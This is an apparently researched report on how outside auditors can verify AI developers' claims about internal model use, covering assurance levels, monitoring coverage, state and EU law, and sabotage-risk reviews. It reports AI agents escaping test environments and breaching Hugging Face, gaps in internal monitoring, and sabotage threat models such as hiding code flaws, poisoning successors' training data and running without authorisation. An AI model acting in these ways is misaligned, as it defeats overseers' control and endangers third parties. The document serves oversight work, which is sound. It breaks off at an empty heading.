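# Third-party verification of AI developers: what outside auditors can and cannot establish about internal model use

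## What an auditor is asked to verify

Staff at artificial intelligence developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their companies' own models to write code, run experiments and test other models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. Internal model use is a developer's running of its own models inside the company, whether or not it ever releases them. Much of the literature calls this "internal deployment". In third-party verification, people outside the company try to find out whether the developer's statements about this use are true. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

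Definitions of internal use vary. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on how the European Union's AI law treats the practice, collects several. One covers systems that only employees, and perhaps a few invited outside experts, can access. Meta's covers models available exclusively to Meta personnel. Internal uses also differ in what the model does and how much it does alone. An engineer might ask a chatbot about a bug, or an agent (a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps) might rewrite training code overnight with nobody watching. Both count as internal use, but an auditor would want to know very different things about them.

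### Why the strongest models may run inside the company first

While a developer tests a model and prepares to release it, the developer's staff can already use it, and it may be better than anything the company sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on internal use, predicted that companies would use their most advanced future systems internally first, and found that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release, and a model can also stay internal for its entire lifetime.

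OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest account of such a case. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and in about May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company was using the model, and the public had no access to it throughout these events. The group saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

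Developers also run models internally to help build their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80% of the company's code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. The internal version of a model may also lack the public version's safeguards. Researchers who test a model often use a "helpful-only" variant, without the guardrails that make the public version refuse dangerous requests.

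Safety worries could widen the capability gap between developers' internal and public models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, relaying a November 2026 Axios report, describes a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying the same report, adds that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Both articles rely on Axios's unnamed sources, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

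Outsiders can see almost none of a developer's internal model use. Anyone can query a released model, compare its answers from month to month and complain in public when it misbehaves. An internal model has no public interface, only employees use it, and the developer controls the machines that hold every record of its activity. Outsiders learn of internal use when the developer chooses to tell them, when an employee talks, or when something goes wrong outside the company. Transformer reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models without guardrails got out of a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, but most internal use leaves no such public evidence.

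For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR assessed the companies in this pilot without tying it to any product launch. But participants could redact their non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its use. METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Even if a developer cooperates fully, an assessor cannot know that a model is the company's most capable one without knowing about all the others.

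### Evaluation, verification, audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and audit, which people often use as synonyms. An evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how well a model writes code that exploits security holes. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. An audit is a structured examination in which a qualified outsider uses non-public information to verify a company's claims and compare its practices with a stated standard.

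Even a perfect evaluation can't verify a company's claim that "the models we use are harmless" unless someone establishes that the evaluated model is the one the company runs internally. Suppose an outside team spends three weeks measuring a model and finds it harmless. If nobody has established that the company uses this model, the finding applies only to the file the company handed over, and the claim remains as uncertain as before.

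Readers of an audit also need to know how sure the auditor is, and accountants have long had standard terms for this. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes two levels of assurance under the international standard ISAE 3000 (Revised). In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though never to zero, and states the conclusion positively, for example that a monitoring control worked. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers less evidence and states the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to their attention to suggest the control had failed.

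The conclusions of reasonable and limited assurance reports sound alike to a layperson, but they can rest on very different amounts of work. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, reasonable assurance takes work comparable to an audit of financial statements. Limited assurance can provide any level of confidence from just below reasonable assurance down to one that is clearly more than inconsequential. A limited assurance report therefore has to summarise what the practitioner did, so that readers can judge how much a finding of no problems means.

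### Three families of claims

Developers make roughly three kinds of claims about internal use. Some concern which models are in use, such as a claim that staff work only with models on a certain list, or that no version without guardrails is available outside the safety team. Others concern how the company trained those models, including how much computing power a run took, what data went in, and whether any run rewarded the model for the wrong thing. The rest concern internal controls, which are the procedures and technical measures that keep internal use within set limits, such as approval before an employee gets access, or software that monitors what agents do.

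Claims about which models are in use are harder to verify than they look, because frontier developers rarely operate only one model. According to Brundage and colleagues, a typical portfolio includes many checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights at different points in training), variants with different later training, research models unknown outside the company, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the flagship product well controlled may be right about that product and still miss the developer's riskiest system. The paper calls this mistake "portfolio blindness".

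The families of claims also depend on one another. "We monitor our strongest model" is a claim about a control, but it is false if the company runs an undisclosed, stronger model that nobody monitors. "We did not train this model on its own reasoning" is a claim about training, and checking it is pointless until the auditor knows which model it refers to.

### Claims that one example can settle, and claims that need completeness

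Verifying the statement "this model was monitored on 3 March" may be fiddly, but it takes a finite number of checks. An auditor can ask for that day's monitoring log, then check that the log is genuine and that it covers the right model.

To verify a claim such as "no other model is in use" or "no run was trained this way", an auditor must establish completeness, meaning that the inventory or log leaves nothing out. Checking the declared models cannot confirm that no others are in use, because a single undeclared model would make the claim false. The auditor would have to search everywhere a model could run, and relies on the company under examination to identify those places. Claims about past training are even harder to verify because they also cover runs that the company has stopped or deleted.

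Sampling a log gives an auditor evidence about the sessions in it, but none about sessions that were never logged. Suppose a company provides a log of 100,000 agent sessions and the auditor checks 300 at random. If the monitor had missed 1% of the sessions, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Finding no missed sessions in the sample is therefore decent evidence that the monitor missed fewer than 1% of the sessions in the log.

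An auditor would benefit from a total that the company finds hard to fake, such as its computing power. Running and training models uses computing power, so an auditor who knows how much a company has can subtract what the declared work used and ask about the remainder. This method, called compute accounting, gives the auditor a specific amount to account for instead of an open-ended search, though some jobs may be too small to show up given rounding. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically hard to do well, and expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to take claims about computing power largely on trust.

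Auditors are already being asked to assess completeness claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation, in which assessors work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single incident would refute this claim, but an assessor could fully confirm it only with a record of all internal use and a method of detecting subversion that misses nothing.

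### A worked example

A developer might well say that "every internal agent running our strongest model is monitored". This statement contains four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**Inventory.** To check the word "strongest", the auditor needs a list of all the company's models and an agreed way of ranking them. Checking the word "every" also requires a list of all the places where the strongest model runs as an agent, including coding tools on employees' machines, automated research jobs, test environments and forgotten scripts. The company can supply a register of deployments, but this only restates its claim in more detail until someone checks it against other evidence. The auditor therefore has to compare the register with records that other people made for other purposes, such as access permissions and allocations of computing power, and interview the staff who run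 the systems.

**Model identity.** The monitoring log records a model's name, but the auditor needs to verify that the weights and settings behind that name match the inventory. One way is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, on the machine where the model runs and compare it with the hash of the declared model. If the auditor lacks that access, Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures, which test whether two models are the same by comparing their behaviour. Settings matter as much as weights, because the same checkpoint may pose quite different risks with a new tool or a looser filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that such "configuration drift" can leave an accurate finding out of date within days or weeks.

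To verify coverage, the auditor needs to compare the number of agent sessions that took place with the number that reached the monitor, using counts from separate systems. The gap can be large. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only some 75% to 94% of traffic qualified for monitoring at all, among agents OpenAI runs internally on GPT-5.5 or on models that match or exceed it. A claim that every one of those agents' sessions was monitored would therefore have been false. METR's estimate spanned 19 percentage points even though its researchers had deep access to the company's systems.

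A control that works on the day of an auditor's visit may have been switched off earlier. Auditors use the term operating effectiveness for whether a control worked throughout a period, as opposed to whether it was well designed. The evidence consists of records of outages, changes to the monitor's settings, alerts and staff responses to them, and ideally the results of test cases planted on dates that the monitoring team did not know in advance.

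The auditor first has to establish what the developer means by "monitored." It might mean that software stores a record, that another model scans it, or that a person reads it. OpenAI describes internal use of its long-running model as monitored both before and after the pause. Both descriptions are true, but the controls were very different, because by the second period the company had added a system that follows a whole session and can stop it.

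Doubts about the four parts also compound. If an auditor were 90% sure of each part, and the parts could fail independently, the auditor should be only about 66% sure of the whole claim. Even if a company produces excellent evidence on coverage and time, the auditor can't be more sure of the claim than of the inventory.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Limited and reasonable assurance come from a profession with a century of practice. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which grade an audit by how much the auditor sees and how much dishonesty the audit could withstand. Brundage's institute, AVERI, exists to promote auditing, though he writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not exactly trying to be the auditor itself. Other co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments. These affiliations don't make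 the scale wrong, and it is the most detailed one available, but its dates and costs are estimates by people who want more auditing.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with the option of turning safety filters off; written statements by the company; some interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
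| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; computing allocations; decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
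| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The levels differ most in how much honesty the auditor assumes from the company. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements and can catch glaring gaps between policy and documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not count this work as an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or a flattering selection of test results, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, provided that the monitoring equipment works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent. An AAL-4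 auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. This level borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still go undetected.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's pilot does not fit neatly on this scale, because it looked at whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but its assessment window was only one month.

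An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the two levels the paper recommends today, can support claims about the systems the auditor has examined, but it cannot support the claim that there are no others. The paper lists undisclosed training runs and undisclosed systems among the things that audits at these levels cannot detect. An AAL-3 audit can detect undisclosed runs above an agreed size, but only if the compute accounting is good enough. Detecting smaller hidden runs requires AAL-4.

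An honest AAL-2 report on the worked example would therefore have to be narrower than the claim the auditor was asked to check. The auditor could report that, in the systems sampled and over the months examined, the agents on the company's list ran the declared model and their sessions reached the monitor. The auditor would have to take the company's word that the list was complete.

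## What the law requires and what it lets an auditor see

Few laws give an auditor who doubts a company's list of models the right to look beyond it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but no outside auditor has a right to check those descriptions. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, the European Commission has the power to inspect, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether that power covers a model used only inside the company.

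| Law | Who must comply | Is internal use covered? | What goes to whom | Who may inspect | Top penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Safety framework to the public; summaries of internal-use risk to a state office | No outside auditor | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
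| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Not specifically | Auditors' methods and governance to the state | Nobody gains a right | Loss of state designation (SB 813) | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 (SB 813) |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, to New York's own office | No outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
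| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report to the public and the state | A yearly independent auditor | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Disputed | Documents to the Commission on request | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

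### California: disclosure without inspection

*AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union to see whether they already applied to internal use. It found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. The paper therefore suggested that regulators might be able to apply existing wording to models the public never sees.

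California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the country's first frontier AI safety law, excludes internal use from its definition of deployment. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, and giving it to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Separate clauses cover internal use. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, which must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law doesn't define.

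The narrow definition of "deploy" matters because deploying a model triggers a public report on it. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. If a company uses a model internally but never releases it, the company does not have to publish this report. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outside auditor would have to ask the company for a copy.

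A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is at least debatable whether the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models met any of these definitions.

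The most useful part of SB 53 for an auditor is its ban on false or misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The Attorney General enforces the law, as Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Still, because the state can sue over a false published account of internal controls, careful companies have a reason to check theirs before publishing.

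### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its definitions and framework duties follow those in California's law almost word for word, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

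The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the law. This legal right is much better than relying on voluntary cooperation. But "materials" most naturally means documents and records, and the audit provisions don't mention interviews with staff, tests of an internal model or inspection of computing clusters. An auditor could argue that monitoring logs are reasonably necessary to judge whether a company followed its framework. That argument looks sound, but the law names nobody to settle the dispute if the company disagrees.

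A company can also control how the auditor examines evidence. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, it may restrict note-taking, forbid copying, require the auditor to read everything on company premises and impose confidentiality. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since documents describing gaps in monitoring would help an attacker. But an auditor who can't keep copies can't return to the evidence when a later finding casts doubt on it, or show it to a second reviewer.

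The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed. That last requirement gives the auditor some leverage, because an auditor who saw only policy documents has to disclose that fact. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If those officials ask for the report, the law entitles them to access only "with redactions". It also exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected that the state might sometimes obtain one.

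Enforcement has a gap too. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill (an earlier text than the signed act) lists failing to have an audit performed among the violations that carry a fine, but not refusing an auditor a particular document. To fine a developer for that refusal, the Attorney General would presumably have to argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the law requires. The engrossed text also rules out private lawsuits for violations, so the auditor couldn't sue under it. Fines in the enacted law are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

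From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but the law does not require it to list the company's models. The inventory of models, which is the record an auditor most needs, will therefore stay with the developer.

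DLA Piper (2026) describes New York's amended RAISE Act and the California and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and places its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department has staff who know how to examine companies, which could matter in time, but for now the act creates no outside audit of internal use.

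### Two California laws that regulate auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as the first framework in the nation for independent assessment. The framework is optional for developers, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

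SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can be designated an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider an auditor's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses, and must set procedures for suspending an auditor that misrepresents its work or has cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations will report on their methods each year. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, the March 2026 version of the bill also barred auditors from disclosing information without authorisation.

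Neither law gives auditors access to a developer, but both could make an audit more valuable. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a standard identified through the new process is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company that expects to be sued might want such an audit for that reason alone. The Illinois law asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist yet for internal AI use. California's working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, may write some of them.

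### The European Union: strong powers, uncertain reach

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model directly. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code.

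These powers are much stronger than anything in the American state laws. A provider that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But only the Commission can use the powers. Article 92 gives none to a private auditor working for a developer, and experts the Commission appoints answer to the Commission.

Whether the EU AI Act covers a model used only inside a company depends on two legal terms. The duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" is broader because it includes supply for the provider's own use, but the Act defines it only for AI systems (a model plus the software around it), not for models.

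On the narrow reading, a company that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff has not supplied it to anyone, so the model is not on the market and the model duties don't apply. Two exemptions in Article 2 support this reading. One covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the other covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

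The broad reading starts from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital lifts the model duties where a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. This limited exception would be pointless if internal use were always outside the Act, so it implies that some internal use counts. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial product looks like a good candidate. The recital also treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent for staff in Dublin could fit that description.

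*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines several arguments that the Act covers models used only inside a company, and the objections to them. The narrow reading, that the Act doesn't cover such use, seems stronger for a model used only by staff in California and never released, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to add duties to them. The broad reading, that the Act does cover it, has a good case where European staff use the model or a product sold in Europe depends on it. The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final decision. The question matters less for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because the duty to assess systemic risk extends to risks from the model's development. The Commission could then ask about the months of internal use before release, but only after those months had passed.

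Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation and a report on each model, including how the company has used it to develop or oversee other models. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The outside evaluation covers the model, so it wouldn't establish whether the company's monitoring of its own agents worked during a given period.

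### What companies have promised voluntarily

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that backed out would face embarrassment but no fine. An auditor hired under it would have whatever access the company's contract allowed.

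The developers' own safety frameworks go back further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

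Independent checking was one of the weak areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal audit, a team of employees who check other employees' work and report separately from them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Neither score measures outside audit directly, but a company without internal audit is harder for an outsider to audit, since outside auditors in other industries often start from the internal team's tests.

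The marks are based on what companies wrote down, and a commitment earns credit regardless of how well it works. A firm with excellent unwritten controls could score badly. Stelling and colleagues also concede that the scoring involves judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, has ties to the earlier work that produced the benchmark. These limits don't undermine the most important finding for auditors, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks. Many important commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say. Some commitments have also weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

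### Auditing against a company's own framework

Vague frameworks are a bigger problem now that laws rely on them. SB 53 and the Illinois law require a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote, and the Illinois auditor checks whether it did. If a framework promises to review monitoring alerts "in a timely manner" and staff take three weeks, the auditor will struggle to call this a deviation. If the framework had promised review within 24 hours, a three-week delay would be a clear failure to comply and could lead to a fine. A company that writes precise commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

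An audit against a company's own framework can show whether the company did what it said it would, and can expose a false public statement. It can't show that the controls were good enough, and clean results at two companies aren't comparable if one promised more than the other. The Illinois law adds some fixed requirements, such as yearly updates to the framework and regular summaries of internal-use risk, but these are procedural, so a company could meet all of them with a monitor that misses most of what its agents do.

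To judge whether a company's safety protocols are adequate, an auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write. The main American attempt to set one is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the bill would require an independent organisation to determine that a company's protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification and so probably favours the bill, explains that the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice.

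Judging whether a company's remaining risk is acceptable would be more useful than the Illinois audit, but much harder. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact about the company's monitoring and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. An external standard improves on a framework only if it is specific. If "acceptable" stays undefined, each verifier will use its own definition, and companies will be tempted to look for a lenient verifier.

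The bill is some way from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, so passage could affect the Illinois law. That law already allows for this in part by letting developers comply through a federal law that the state has designated, if the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois.

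### Legal limits on evidence

Even an auditor with a right of access will meet material that the company can't or won't hand over. Companies most readily cite trade secrets, but under the Illinois law these mainly limit what the public learns. The company may set conditions on how the auditor reads secret material and may redact it from the published report, but the law gives it no general right to withhold material the auditor needs because it is a trade secret. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. EU law similarly lets the Commission see trade secrets and requires it to protect them.

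Legal privilege is a more serious obstacle. In the United States, a company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so a monitoring log doesn't become privileged because a lawyer has read it. But companies often ask lawyers to investigate incidents, and the frankest account of what went wrong may then be privileged. If the company voluntarily shows that account to an outside auditor, it usually waives the privilege, and people suing the company could then demand the account too.

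Courts are more lenient about documents prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up protection for such documents by sharing them with its financial auditor. The Illinois audit provisions don't address privilege, so a developer's lawyers will probably advise caution. An auditor can work around a withheld memo by asking for the original logs and interviewing the engineers, but this means repeating much of the investigation.

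Logs of internal use also contain other people's information. An employee may have pasted a colleague's performance review into a chatbot, or an agent may have opened a customer's files while fixing a bug. Where the EU's data protection law (GDPR) applies, the company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and may share no more than the purpose requires. Its contracts with customers may be stricter. Companies can remove names and content before an auditor sees the logs. The redacted logs are adequate for counting how many sessions reached a monitor, but much less useful for judging whether an agent in one of those sessions tried to deceive someone. The company also chooses what to remove, unless the auditor can supervise the process.

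Security restrictions are the hardest to dispute, because thieves would value copies of a model's weights or a list of its unpatched vulnerabilities. Letting auditors examine such material on the company's premises is a reasonable compromise, but if they can't take notes, their report will depend on memory.

An auditor's ability to challenge any of these limits depends on the source of its right of access. Most outside assessment today relies on contracts and goodwill. METR's pilot with four developers let any of them withdraw silently, and an assessor whose access comes from a contract can demand only what the contract lists. If the company breaks the contract, the assessor can complain, resign or sue, but the company is also a potential client. A statutory right applies to every company the law covers, including those that would never have volunteered, and the company can't bargain it away.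 The Illinois audit will combine the two, with the statute guaranteeing access in general terms and the security protocols and engagement contract determining what the auditor sees in practice.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state attorney general has stronger tools than any hired auditor, and California's has begun to use them. In October 2026, Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and on 16 November it sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it.

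IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. There is no separate claim under SB 53. The state wants injunctions, restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, so court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices would matter far more than the penalties.

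OpenAI disclosed to Bonta's office over 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during testing, according to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it. These are not all confirmed attacks, but they are far more than the single breach that made the news. The complaint also alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If so, even a state with subpoena power is still relying on the company's own count.

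OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can use pre-trial discovery to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. It could then test OpenAI's statements about its internal controls against evidence that OpenAI did not choose to publish.

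## The developer's documents and what its staff say

Outside reviewers mostly work from documents the developer wrote about itself and from what its employees are willing to tell them. Few can demand a company's emails or question its engineers under oath.

A document-based review starts with a claim by the company, such as that the risk from its internal use of a model is very low. The company gives the reviewers the report that argues for this claim, ideally without redactions. The reviewers send written questions about the report's weak points, ask the company to confirm a list of assumptions (an assurance checklist), and interview employees to check whether their accounts match the company's answers. They then write up their findings, and the company usually checks the text for secrets before publication.

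METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assesses sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic says it released the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The company concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

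### What Anthropic shared

Anthropic considered nine ways a model could do such damage. Several involve internal use, such as a model hiding flaws in the company's code, poisoning the training data of its successors, or continuing to run inside the company without authorisation. Anthropic argued against all nine by claiming that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

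On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft and a version showing its proposed redactions. It also shared a critique by an internal team, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below a key threshold for autonomy. METR also had permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen while testing an early version of Opus 4, which gave the reviewers a source outside the company.

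Because METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, it could tell readers that the redactions were small and that the public report marked each one. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the increase in effective computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these details secret. It confirmed that Anthropic had supplied an estimate of the computing increase but could not directly verify it, so readers of the public report have no outside confirmation that the estimate is right.

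### The assurance checklist

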